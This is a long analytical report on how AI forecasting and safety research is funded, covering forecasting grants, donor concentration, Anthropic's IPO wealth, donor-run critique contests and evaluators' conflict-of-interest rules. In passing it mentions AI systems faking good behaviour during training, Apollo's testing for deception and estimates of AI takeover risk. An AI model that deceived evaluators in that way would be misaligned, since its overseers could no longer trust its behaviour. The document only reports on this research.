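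The guess looks low for recent years, since Coefficient's Forecasting Fund alone gave $15.9 million in 2025, though some of that may have gone to other subjects. The point about comparisons is stronger, because if the money would otherwise go to AI safety, Abramovitch has to argue that forecasting achieves less than AI safety research. Another commenter noticed that his list of visible successes included no technical advance in AI safety.

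Donors sometimes defend risky grants on the ground that most will fail but a few large successes will make up for the rest. Abramovitch answers that such a donor has to stop when the successes do not come. How soon depends on how likely each grant was to succeed. Suppose that each of the 31 forecasting grants Open Philanthropy had counted by late 2025 had an independent 5% chance of a large success. The chance of no large successes would be about 20% (0.95³¹ ≈ 0.20), so that result would not be very surprising. If each grant had a 10% chance, the chance of no large successes would be only about 4%, so a donor who had assumed those odds and saw none should conclude that the odds were too high.

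A grant investigator at Founders Pledge with a strong forecasting record thought it was too early to know. FRI was only a little over three years old when Abramovitch's post appeared. But Tetlock's research is much older, and Abramovitch reasonably asked when supporters would be willing to give up.

### Platforms, teams and institutions

Abramovitch argues that if forecasts were as useful as people claim, funders would spend most of their money on teams of forecasters or on subsidies for markets about important questions. Instead, they spent it on platforms and software, which he thinks investors would have financed anyway. Kalshi and Polymarket, two commercial prediction markets, have each raised billions of dollars, and he estimates that trading on all such markets totals roughly $500 billion a year. He sees little use in knowing the odds on every basketball player's performance or on whether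 bitcoin will rise in the next five minutes.

Several people who work in forecasting criticize how donors spent their money. The Swift Centre's director objects to the spending on platforms and thinks donors never properly funded efforts to bring forecasting into institutions. Another forecaster at the centre would have preferred donors to fund small, unusual projects rather than give large grants to established groups.

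Abramovitch calls it something of a cop-out to excuse forecasting because donors spent the money badly, but that excuse follows from his own account. If donors mostly funded websites, the lack of better decisions is evidence about websites, and much weaker evidence about what a team could achieve by working with a minister on a question the minister has to decide.

Abramovitch's evidence bears most directly on new platforms and attempts to popularise forecasting, which are only part of the field as the Founders Pledge employee divides it in the previous section. The employee thinks the best case for donor money lies in changing how institutions work, and cites a large Founders Pledge grant to start a forecasting practice at an international security think tank. Almost everyone the employee interviewed about it regarded accurate forecasts as close to a side effect. They valued the process,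 in which staff have to agree on useful questions, break their reasoning into parts and bring disagreements into the open. If they are right, a forecasting exercise may be worth paying for even if nobody buys the forecast. But the institution itself gets those benefits, so free riding cannot explain why it needs a donor to pay for them.

The employee also conceded to Abramovitch that if human forecasters were really so useful, good ones would earn much more than they do, because finance could profit from small gains in accuracy.

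Abramovitch suspects that asking three smart people would be more useful than running a crowd forecast. A researcher who works with the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of what studies will find, replied that asking three people is a kind of forecasting, and that research can improve it. In the researcher's data, combining forecasts cut the mean squared error (the average squared gap between forecast and result) by about 60%, and five forecasts were enough to get much of that benefit. Further small adjustments removed about 60% of the remaining error, leaving about 16% of the original.

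Those gains come from social science and may not carry over to AI. People who answer questions on that platform often know the subject and the methods well. Another commenter doubted that detailed technical questions on Metaculus attract enough people with that knowledge for the crowd's forecasts to help.

### Enjoyment and self-interest

Abramovitch's leading theory is that funding continues for cultural reasons. He says forecasting lets people be right when others are wrong. Someone who moves the price of an AI question from 57% to 53% can feel that they have improved the world's knowledge, but he thinks they have mostly played a game. He estimates that the two communities have put thousands of person-years into forecasting, and he does not mind if they continue it as a hobby.

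The Founders Pledge employee agreed that effective altruists rate forecasting more highly than the evidence supports. The commenter who estimated $10 million a year was less sure that this high regard explained the grants, because funders seemed to put little effort into forecasting compared with other areas. Prediction markets had changed what people chose to research in two of three offices where that commenter had spent time.

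Even a correct explanation of why people like forecasting would not show whether it works, since people can also enjoy useful activities. The cultural theory explains why donors might keep funding forecasting after it has failed, so Abramovitch has to show separately that it has failed.

Abramovitch applied similar reasoning to Rosenberg's defence of FRI. He wrote that it is hard to persuade people of something when their jobs depend on not believing it, so people who forecast for a living should assume that they overrate forecasting's usefulness. He offered to sign a confidentiality agreement to see FRI's private examples of influence. He also asked FRI to estimate how much money each changed decision was worth and how much FRI had raised the chance of the change.

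The second request is reasonable but may be hard to meet, because FRI's honest answer would probably be a small percentage of a large sum. For example, if FRI raised the chance of a $500 million improvement by one percentage point, its contribution would be worth $5 million. When the social science researcher suggested adding up the possible effects on organisations that together spend more than $100 billion a year, Abramovitch objected that people are bad at estimating small percentages of large sums.

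His warning about self-interest is a good reason to discount what forecasters say about their own value, but it also applies to critics of the grants. The Swift Centre's director, for example, wants donors to pay for applied forecasting, which the centre sells. Not all forecasters overrate their work, either. In one yearly survey, hundreds of people predict AI test scores and company revenues. An organiser of the survey logged only 18 hours setting up the 2026 edition and still called the decision to run it borderline.

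Outside evidence would help more than arguments about motives. Rosenberg said FRI had mostly shown its confidential cases to its funders and let them judge the value. That is a real check, but funders have some reason to think well of grants they have already made. The social science researcher, who does the platform work unpaid, is planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions. The trial would rely much less on people's opinions of their own work.

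### The closure of the Forecasting Fund

Coefficient Giving, the largest forecasting donor, had already closed its separate forecasting fund by the time readers were debating Abramovitch's post. It announced the closure on 25 February 2026 but planned to continue evaluating proposals it had already received, and the fund had stopped operating by 30 March. Coefficient Giving now makes its key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI.

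Coefficient gave no reason for the closure in either notice, so the closure is not evidence that the grantmaker had come to share Abramovitch's view. Coefficient also wrote that its grantmakers often test their judgment by forecasting the results of their grants.

Abramovitch was happy that the fund closed, though he did not expect Coefficient's forecasting grants to fall below $5 million in 2026 or 2027. He had no firm view on whether having a separate fund was better or worse. A commenter thought the change would make the grants more useful, because staff would presumably judge them by the same criteria as other grants from the same fund. A proposal to forecast AI risks would then have to compete with proposals to reduce those risks, which would be a demanding test that doesn't require a paying client.

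### The Swift Centre's clients

The Swift Centre's business model is close to what Abramovitch recommends because the work starts with a client's problem. Besides written forecasts, Swift Centre's *Our Services* lists training, workshops for a client's own staff, joint projects and regular updates. The centre helps clients decide what to ask, then explains what a figure such as 58% should mean for their plans.

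Swift Centre's *Client Case Studies* gives three examples. Google DeepMind hired the centre to forecast how future AI systems would perform on tests of ability that DeepMind had developed. DeepMind's staff could read the forecasters' reasoning and question them while they worked, and the company published the final forecasts in a paper. Metrea, an aerospace company, had its own risk specialists work with the centre's forecasters to study threats to its business in a volatile region. Open Nuclear Network, a nonprofit, had the centre lead a forecasting workshop for technical experts.

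These cases show that some organisations will pay for judgmental forecasting, including forecasts about AI. They are also sales material, and the centre published praise from two of the clients but no prices, forecast scores or comparison with what the clients' own staff would have predicted. The praise is some evidence that the forecasts were useful, but much weaker evidence that they were accurate.

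The DeepMind project also combined private and public work, since one company paid for it and anyone could read the forecasts in its paper. FRI has some clients too, according to the commenter who estimated $10 million a year and mentioned AI companies that pay FRI for forecasts to use in safety planning.

Some of the Swift Centre's client income is charitable money. In *Swift Centre Alternative Protein Forecasting*, Open Philanthropy recommended a $115,200 contract for forecasts about substitutes for animal products, which it treated as an experiment and vetted less than usual. Open Philanthropy's *Swift Centre Forecasting Workshops* describes a $200,000 grant for workshops for British policymakers and a public report. The protein contract bought information relevant to Open Philanthropy's own work, but the workshop grant paid for training on behalf of officials, so it doesn't show what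 they would have paid themselves.

### Why QURI did not become a business

The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) is a useful case because its founder considered selling its products and decided against it. Ozzie Gooen started QURI in 2019 to build software to help researchers with important problems. It maintained Guesstimate, a spreadsheet whose cells can hold a range of values instead of a single number, and developed Squiggle, a programming language for the same kind of estimate.

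Gooen (2026) announced in June, in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, that QURI would keep its main software running but do no new research or development. It has no full-time employees left. QURI is also closing two older products, Metaforecast and the forecasting application Foretold, which had not worked for some time.

Gooen had earlier tried to turn Guesstimate into a business, and concluded that it would be a struggle unless he made the product quite different. A version for the property industry, for instance, might have sold well but would have been nearly useless to the charities he wanted to help. When a reader asked again in 2026, Gooen said the market was small and he was not sure Squiggle offered large companies enough, especially now that language models were changing how people make such calculations. He also found working with nonprofits more motivating than pursuing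 corporate contracts.

Donors were not a dependable alternative. Raising money had been difficult, although QURI mostly made yearly requests for much less than $1 million. Gooen recalled that the FTX Future Fund and later Coefficient's Forecasting Fund had been interested in this kind of work, but "both closed fairly quickly". When FTX collapsed, QURI also lost its most ambitious user, the Future Fund, whose staff had been using QURI's tools for a large analysis of their grants' cost-effectiveness. Gooen wrote that most effective-altruist funders now concentrate on other areas, such as technical AI safety and biological risks.

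Lack of money was only part of the reason for stopping. Gooen felt constrained by QURI's computing budget and had become more worried that advanced AI might arrive soon. He then received an offer to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind and judged that he could do more good there. QURI has enough committed funding to maintain its software for at least four years.

Abramovitch could take the case as support, since seven years of work produced no product that could earn enough to cover its development costs. But a commercial Guesstimate would have served different people, so the failure to build one is weak evidence about Guesstimate's value to charities. Charging the charities and research groups would have been a better test, because they were using the tools for their own decisions and few could have relied on another organisation to buy the analysis they needed. QURI released Squiggle free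 as open-source software, so its users never had to show how much they valued it.

### How much a missing client counts

Potential buyers may be unwilling to pay much for research because it has little value or because they expect to benefit from it without paying. How far a donor should lower their opinion of unsold work therefore depends on who could have bought it.

Suppose a donor initially thinks a project is equally likely to be valuable or worthless, and that a worthless project fails to find a client 95% of the time. If the project publishes its forecasts for thousands of readers, even a valuable project might fail to find a client 70% of the time. If it has no client, the donor should then lower the chance that it is valuable from 50% to 0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.95), or about 42%. If the project instead privately answers one company's questions, a valuable project might fail to find a client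 only 20% of the time, and the chance should fall to 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.95), or about 17%.

The percentages are invented, but the reasoning holds for any similar ones. A Metaculus question about AI in the 2030s has thousands of potential readers but no obvious buyer, so a lack of clients is weak evidence about its value. A company is an obvious buyer for a workshop on its own plans. If such workshops did not sell, donors should count that against them, and by the same reasoning the Swift Centre's sales count in favor of applied forecasting.

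Having customers does not prove that work is valuable to society either. Abramovitch says that people trade hundreds of billions of dollars a year on markets he considers mostly useless. A donor who looked only at revenue would prefer Kalshi to FRI without learning which of them improves important decisions.

Donors could test demand without insisting on payment. Before funding a forecast, they could ask that a named official or organisation write the question, identify the decision that depends on it and agree to spend staff time on the answer. People with no budget for forecasts could still do this. If nobody would do it even for a free forecast, free riding would be a poor explanation, because an official with a decision to make gains nothing by waiting for someone else to ask about it.

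## The view that a few donors shape what the field concludes

Even a forecast with a named user can lean towards the opinions of whoever paid for it. Critics who worry about this bias cite donor concentration, the dependence of many research groups on one or a few donors. The clearest case is Epoch AI, which gets about 96% of its listed donations from Coefficient Giving. The critics argue that when a donor with firm opinions about AI pays for most of a field, the field will tend to share those opinions, even if no one is dishonest.

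### Critics inside and outside the field

*The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, describes the people and organisations that use private philanthropy to reduce extreme risks from AI, a group that overlaps heavily with the producers of AI forecasts. By 2023 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) had granted the field $330 million. The money paid for fellowships, conferences, academic research and new organisations, and Campos and Schiff think it let the donor spread its strategic preferences and ideology through all of them. They also warn that a movement with a few rich donors takes on those donors' risks. They give the example of Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of FTX. The company's collapse ended the Future Fund.

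The chapter also cites Lazar and Nelson (2023) for the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture". Campos and Schiff trace this partly to the rationalist community, which grew up around one blog and a core set of essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky and likes to settle ethical as well as factual questions by calculation. Donors are therefore at most one cause of this shared culture. With fifty donors, none of them dominant, people in the field might still think much as they do now if those donors all came from that community.

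Coefficient conceded in an October 2025 post that it held "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety and asked other donors to correct its blind spots, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (March 2026).

*This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that senior figures in the Trump administration began attacking effective altruism in September 2026. They complained that the movement promotes AI "doom". *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) also reports the reply that the attacks distract from growing public concern about AI. The administration's complaint is about the movement's message, which could be right or wrong regardless of who paid for it.

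A Washington Examiner investigation that month made a narrower claim about independence. In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) wrote that allies of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, back organisations that warn about AI's possible harms.

Wang (2026) went further in *INVESTIGATION*, an article in the Stanford Review, a student publication. Wang alleged "a premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown, using political action committees, philanthropies, research nonprofits and advocacy groups. Supporting that allegation requires evidence of planning beyond shared donors.

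Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to slow AI down, makes nearly the opposite accusation. Wang describes a donor network that wants a slowdown, but Elmore says Coefficient, the network's largest donor, refuses to fund PauseAI US because the grantmaker serves Anthropic's interests. Both could be partly right if Coefficient wants regulation but not a halt. Neither accusation shows that a particular forecast would have come out differently with another funder.

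### Four routes from money to conclusions

A donor's influence starts with the choice of grantees. Early grantmakers in AI safety had no specialised degrees or records of success to go by, as Campos and Schiff point out, so they had to judge applicants' thinking for themselves. A grantmaker who has spent years on AI timelines will find it hard to judge an applicant's reasoning separately from whether they agree with its conclusions.

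Donors also choose which questions get studied. Suppose one pays for ten studies of how AI could help someone start an epidemic and one study of how AI could speed up vaccines. Even if all eleven were accurate, a minister who read them would get a lopsided picture of AI's risks and benefits. Mistakes of this kind are hard to notice afterwards. Campos and Schiff write that if funders put little money into an area early on, they may never learn whether it was promising.

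Self-censorship comes later, when a group needs its grant renewed. Suppose a group receives $10 million from one donor and has a 90% chance of renewal. Its director thinks that publishing a report criticising the donor's strategy might lower the chance to 80%. The expected cost of publishing is then $1 million, which could easily exceed the cost of the research. If ten donors gave $1 million each and the report would annoy only one of them, the expected cost would be $100,000.

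The director may avoid criticism even if the donor wouldn't mind it, because the director acts on a guess about how the donor will react. A grant agreement can promise editorial independence, meaning that researchers may publish their findings whatever the donor thinks of them. That protects reports already written, but the director may still decide not to start one that the donor might dislike.

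There is little public evidence of how often this happens, because an unwritten report leaves no trace. Transformer is one counterexample. Its article reported Elmore's accusation and described Coefficient's influence on AI safety research as outsized, while disclosing that Coefficient is Transformer's primary funder.

Finally, a donor can shape conclusions when others defer to its published views. Open Philanthropy paid other people to study AI timelines and also wrote its own long reports on them, which other funders relied on. In 2022 Nick Beckstead, then at the Future Fund, explained why he put a 20% chance on artificial general intelligence (AGI) arriving by 2043, meaning AI that could replace human labour in practically any job. He cited Open Philanthropy's reports heavily because he thought they were very good and knew them well. A reader who saw similar estimates from both funders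 might have counted them as two independent opinions, although one drew on the other.

Deferring to a donor's work can be reasonable when it is the best available. It becomes a problem when people lose track of where an estimate came from, because they can then mistake repetitions of an error in the original report for independent confirmation.

### How selection moves an average

Donors can change a field's apparent opinion by choosing whom to fund, even if nobody changes their mind. This is a selection effect, in which published work leans one way because of who is hired or funded.

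Take 200 researchers, of whom 50 expect advanced AI in 2030, 50 in 2040, 50 in 2050 and 50 in 2060. Their average is 2045. A donor who expects AI fairly soon funds 60% of the 2030 group, 40% of the 2040 group, 20% of the 2050 group and 10% of the 2060 group. That makes 30, 20, 10 and 5 researchers, or 65 in total, and their average is

(30 × 2030 + 20 × 2040 + 10 × 2050 + 5 × 2060) ÷ 65 ≈ 2038.5.

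The average forecast is now six and a half years earlier. Half of the original researchers expected advanced AI by 2040, compared with 77% of the funded ones. The share expecting it in 2060 has fallen from a quarter to about 8%. A journalist who surveyed all 65 funded researchers would get a misleading impression of what the original 200 think, even though the answers would be honest.

A larger survey would not help, because with 2,000 researchers and the same funding rates, the funded average would still be 2038.5. Someone who knew the rates could bring the average back to 2045 by counting each funded researcher in the 2060 group ten times, each one in the 2050 group five times, and so on. But outsiders seldom know whom a donor turned down.

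The effect can also build up, since donors pay to train new researchers. Suppose the next 200 people to enter the field take on their teachers' views in the same proportions as the 65, and the donor applies the same rates again. The funded average then falls to about 2034.7.

The funding rates are invented, and the example shows only that selective funding moves the average forecast, which could become more or less accurate. If advanced AI arrives in 2035, the funded researchers' average will have been closer than the average of all 200. The donor may have preferred the 2030 group because its members had better evidence. Researchers also select themselves, since someone who expects advanced AI in 2060 has less reason to make a career of preparing for it. Any of these causes could explain differences between actual groups of forecasters.

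### Whether more donors would help

The usual remedy for donor concentration is to add donors, but how much this helps depends on how the donors differ. Suppose a second donor has the opposite tastes, funding 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% of the four groups, and never picks anyone the first donor has funded. Together they fund 35, 30, 30 and 35 researchers, and the average returns to 2045. If the second donor instead has the same tastes as the first and applies the same rates to the people the first rejected, the average moves only from 2038.5 to 2039.5.

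Adding donors does more to reduce self-censorship. Even if the donors agree with one another, each can do less damage by leaving, provided they do not all take offence at the same report.

The field already has other sources of funding, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Audacious Project, governments and paying clients. Even a single donor can draw on people who disagree, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund does with its twelve evaluators.

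Researchers who share donors also disagree in public. Campos and Schiff describe a movement split over whether to pause AI development or use advanced models to help with safety research, and over whether companies such as Anthropic do more good than harm. The same people disagreed about Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Some thought it had made AI more dangerous by speeding up progress, while others replied that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere and that the grant had given safety some influence there. These disputes suggest that researchers don't simply repeat their main donor's opinions, although people can argue fiercely about strategy and still share an assumption that advanced AI will arrive soon.

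Agreement can also arise without donor influence. If most forecasters see the same rapid progress in AI, their forecasts should move towards similar dates whoever pays them.

The practical defence of Coefficient is that few others offered to fund the work. If it had given less to avoid dominating the field, the field would probably have been smaller, with fewer opinions in it. This defence was stronger when no other large source of money was expected.

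### The new money from Anthropic

All seven of Anthropic's cofounders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Chief executive Dario Amodei worries that AI could concentrate wealth to a degree that "will break society" (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*). In March 2026 Transformer estimated that the seven pledges would be worth $37.8 billion. By October the figure was nearly $80 billion (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). At the price of the company's November public share offering, it was $112 billion (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*).

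Anthropic had already let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares in a sale that opened in February. The public offering raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* calls it the largest in history. Trading began on 19 November. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the shares closed at $97.17 that day and at $87.64 on 23 November.

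The cofounders' pledges are only part of the money. Anthropic also matches the shares that about half its staff have pledged to charity, at three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. The company has also put 5% of its shares into its own Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) rules out using those shares for lobbying or political giving and mentions large donations to traditional nonprofits as one possible use.

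| Source | Estimated value | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Cofounders' pledges | $112 billion at $83 a share | not legally binding; cofounders may have to hold most shares for up to a year |
| Staff pledges | about $23 billion at $95 a share | many staff cannot sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match | about $53 billion at $95 a share | depends on staff pledges |
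| Public Benefit Fund | about $74 billion at $87.64 a share | no timetable for spending |

None of these pledges is set aside for forecasting or strategy research. But if a thousandth of the cofounders' money went to such research, that would be $112 million, more than twice the total donations on Epoch's public list.

These donors would have a stake in one company, Anthropic, and Transformer predicted that they would favour work compatible with the company's plans. Such work includes research on making AI systems behave as intended, practical proposals for governing AI, and the outside tests that feed into Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous abilities in its models. Transformer expected the donors to give little to groups such as PauseAI or to groups that want less regulation. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and led the policy's latest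 revision at Anthropic, has argued for measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down. Critics call this motivated reasoning. A commenter on the EA Forum predicted that donors from the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them".

The timeline forecasts that would suit such donors are less obvious. A prediction that AI will do most office work by 2030 makes Anthropic's shares look cheap, but it could also frighten legislators into passing rules that lower the company's profits. Self-interest may matter less than who chose to work at Anthropic. People who expected AI progress to stall had little reason to join, so the staff will probably have most sympathy with the 2030 and 2040 groups in the example, and may fund them out of sincere agreement.

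The field's income would also rise and fall with one share price. Canelakes calculates that the staff pledges, the match and the fund together lost about $12 billion in value when the shares fell from about $95 to $87.64 within days. That is more than the roughly $8 billion Coefficient has directed to all causes since 2014. Safety groups were already waiting for this money before the offering. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that Redwood Research, which investigated a security breach involving OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36 million grant, and that the next wave of such funding depended on the AI companies' share offerings.

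Anthropic's staff may not all fund the same work. The company has about 5,300 employees, and thousands of people giving separately could support a wider range of work than one foundation does. Nearly 30 employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco early in 2026. That was more than twice the combined number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab, but still a tiny part of Anthropic's workforce. Many gifts may go to malaria nets or other causes unrelated to AI. Some recipients also limit which gifts they accept, as METR does with gifts from people at AI companies.

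OpenAI could become another source of funding. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the two companies' share offerings to create the world's largest charitable organisations. Donors with stakes in one company might gladly fund research that embarrasses a competitor, but they would have little reason to fund research that embarrasses both.

How diverse the new funding is will depend on who decides where it goes. A busy engineer with $5 million to give may hand it to an adviser, and Coefficient now runs funds for outside donors who give more than $250,000 a year. If a thousand employees give through the same existing fund, the field gains no new grantmaker. According to Pollard, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July that there was plenty of room for others and that he did not expect Coefficient to be "overwhelmingly dominant".

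Coefficient also has ties to Anthropic. Its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in the company. A spokesperson said that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, had moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. The transfer addresses personal gain, but the nonprofit still has more to give away when Anthropic does well.

### Paying people to disagree

Two donors have tried to counter their own influence by offering prizes for arguments against their views. The Future Fund was the first, in September 2022. Beckstead wrote that the fund's interest in AI depended on difficult judgements that outsiders had not examined enough, and that a mistake could misdirect hundreds of millions of dollars. The fund published its probabilities and promised $500,000 to anyone whose analysis moved one of them past a stated threshold. It offered $1.5 million for larger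 changes to two of the probabilities.

| Question | Starting estimate | $500,000 prize | $1.5 million prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% or lower, 45% or higher | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% or lower | none |
| Catastrophe from loss of control, if AGI comes by 2070 | 15% | 7% or lower, 35% or higher | below 3% or above 75% |

Because the fund had published its numbers in advance, it could not easily praise a critic and carry on as before. The judges still had an obvious conflict of interest. Beckstead acknowledged that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit that it had been a mistake. The fund therefore arranged for a separate panel of superforecasters to review some entries and secure prizes for people the fund had passed over. But the panel was to see only entries that readers had voted for or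 nominated, and the fund itself planned to rely partly on people it trusted when deciding what to read closely. An unpopular argument from someone unknown to the fund could therefore have been passed over before any judge considered it.

FTX went bankrupt before the December deadline, the fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes would probably never be paid. The fund therefore never reported whether an entry had changed its estimates. The contest still produced some public criticism. AI Alignment Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* lists essays such as Katja Grace's "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case", which disputes the standard argument that AI threatens human survival.

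Open Philanthropy then ran a smaller contest, offering $225,000 for six essays that could influence its views on AI timelines and risk. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) called it the "spiritual successor" to the abandoned contest. Prize size no longer depended on how far an essay moved a published probability.

Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, named six winning entries out of 135. One first prize of $50,000 went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. The other went to Quintin Pope, who argued that human evolution is no evidence that AI's abilities will suddenly outpace its good behaviour. David Wheaton won $37,500 for arguing that AI systems are, by default, very unlikely to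 fake good behaviour during training, and Zach Freitas-Groff won the same amount for estimating the risk of an AI takeover from comparable events. Third prizes of $25,000 went to Michael Cohen, for arguing that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe, and to Alex Bates, for work on how uncertainty affects estimates of AI risk.

A reader asked how much the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's views. Schukraft answered that staff held a range of opinions, and that the winning entries together had not moved the judges' views "a ton". When another reader asked for specific changes of mind, Schukraft reported none. The judges had not endorsed everything in the winning essays, and they liked some entries because those entries argued clearly for conclusions the judges rejected.

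That result does not prove that the judges were closed-minded. They may have already known most of the arguments, and some readers thought several of the winners were weak. But without estimates from before and after the contest, outsiders cannot tell whether the judges considered the arguments fairly or were only being polite.

Schukraft also wrote that the winning entries were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges were, which was unsurprising in a contest that sought challenges to the donor's views. One entry that did not win, by Marius Hobbhahn, challenged the donor from the other direction, arguing that a well-known Open Philanthropy model put advanced AI too far in the future. That may have been the more useful challenge, because experts have since often underestimated AI progress.

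Prizes can also add to deference. Zach Stein-Perlman, a commenter, thought some of the contest's winners offered very weak evidence and worried that people would put them on reading lists because Open Philanthropy had chosen them. Stein-Perlman recommended three better works on when powerful AI might appear, two of them by Open Philanthropy's own researchers.

Open Philanthropy gave the Forecasting Research Institute a separate $75,000 prize for what it considered the best recent challenge to its views from outside the essay contest. This was a 2022 tournament in which experts and superforecasters estimated risks to human survival and tried to persuade one another. Open Philanthropy had not paid for the tournament specifically. But in December 2022, two months after the tournament ended, it recommended $6.3 million for the institute's future research, 28 times the prize money in the essay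 contest.

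## Two views on taking money from AI companies

AI companies have more money than most donors and know more about their own systems than outsiders do. Researchers who measure or forecast AI progress usually want the companies' cooperation, and have to decide whether to take their money too. METR, which tests AI agents, refuses company money. Epoch AI sells work to several of the companies whose models it measures, under conditions meant to protect its findings.

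One view is that researchers should refuse money from AI companies, because anyone hoping for another contract next year has a reason to be lenient with the client. The other is that they should accept it, because fees leave more money for public research and charities shouldn't have to pay for checks on commercial products. Under either policy, companies can still influence researchers by hiring them or by withholding access to unreleased models.

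### What METR refuses and what it accepts

METR has a particular reason to guard its reputation, because many timeline forecasts start from its data. *Why donate?* cites METR's finding that the length of tasks AI agents can complete has doubled about every seven months for six years. If agents can now do tasks that take a person eight hours, reaching tasks that take a working month of 160 hours would require about 4.3 doublings, or 30 months. If the true doubling time were eight months, it would take 35 months. A small bias in METR's measurements would therefore shift many other people's forecasts.

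METR refuses money from AI companies. It also cannot accept gifts made by employees of frontier AI companies (those building the most advanced models) or at those employees' direction. Covering gifts made at their direction matters because wealthy people often give through funds that somebody else legally controls. METR also promises to reduce its conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose any that remain in its assessments of companies.

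METR's rule on gifts from AI company employees used to be looser. In a 2025 fundraising appeal, METR was open to such gifts as long as they didn't come from senior decision-makers and together made up less than half of its funding. It gave this as an example of the conflicting incentives it still faced.

That limit was generous. If METR had raised $20 million in a year, junior staff at a single company could have supplied $9.9 million of it, and a harsh report on their employer might have upset all of them at once. The stricter rule also costs METR more in lost donations than it would have in 2025, because Anthropic's share offering has since made many Anthropic employees rich. METR's donation page does not mention former employees, who may still hold shares in the company they left.

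METR does accept free access to models and "significant free tokens" (tokens are the small units of text by which companies measure use). It uses them for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. METR doesn't publish their value, but it could be large. If each of the 25 people METR lists as technical staff used $500 of tokens a day for 250 working days, the total would be about $3.1 million a year. That rate would be modest by industry standards. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers at OpenAI use up to $23,000 of AI a day.

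METR could buy tokens if a company stopped giving them away, but it could not buy access to unreleased models. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, on terms described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). No company could block the public report, and METR considered this an improvement on earlier arrangements. But each company could decide which of its non-public information METR disclosed, and could quietly withdraw before approving any of it. If the company with the worst practices had withdrawn, the report would have covered only the others, and readers would not have known that one was missing.

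METR also acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had affected its judgement. It objected to relatively few redactions, left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A paid contractor might have made the same choices.

Even so, METR has criticised a company that gave it access. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence for it inadequate. METR reports that Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. Anthropic had also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders could have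 noticed if none appeared. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove sensitive details but not stop a review.

### Epoch's and Apollo's conditions

Epoch AI lists work with four leading AI developers. It built a mathematics test for OpenAI and, in 2026, audited the test's data and worked on a way to verify answers to unsolved problems. It ran a small pilot for Anthropic in 2024 and evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI in 2025. Epoch also lists METR, for a software engineering test it worked on in 2025.

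Epoch's policy of matching consultants' prices is partly meant to keep it from accidentally subsidising its clients. If a project for OpenAI cost Epoch $200,000 in staff time and Epoch charged $150,000, Epoch's donors would in effect be giving OpenAI $50,000. Charging $300,000 would instead leave Epoch $100,000 for its public databases.

Before taking a contract, Epoch AI asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything publishable, whether the work will deepen its own understanding of AI, and whether the client makes important decisions. The question about editorial independence was not on the list Epoch gave in June 2025 when it explained how it chose partners, though it did promise then to report what the data showed. The current list also includes a commitment to disclose industry sponsorship and any agreement that gives a company access to data.

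Epoch has financial ties to the industry through its investments as well as its clients. It keeps part of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares, within a diversified portfolio, so that it will have more to spend if AI turns out to matter a great deal. This is a sensible hedge, but it means Epoch gains a little when investors become more optimistic about AI, and many investors read Epoch's work on the subject.

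Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, goes further and generally asks companies to pay. (Its co-founder Marius Hobbhahn also co-founded Epoch.) *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair market value, as they do in larger and older industries. Apollo refuses any fee that depends on the result, and any grant or investment from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also bars staff from evaluating companies in which they have a financial interest.

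Apollo and METR therefore agree about gifts but disagree about fees. A gift has no agreed price, so the recipient may feel grateful or worry about losing the next one. A fee for a defined job limits what each side owes the other. Apollo also bans fees that depend on results, but the ban covers only the current contract, and the client can still choose another evaluator for the next one.
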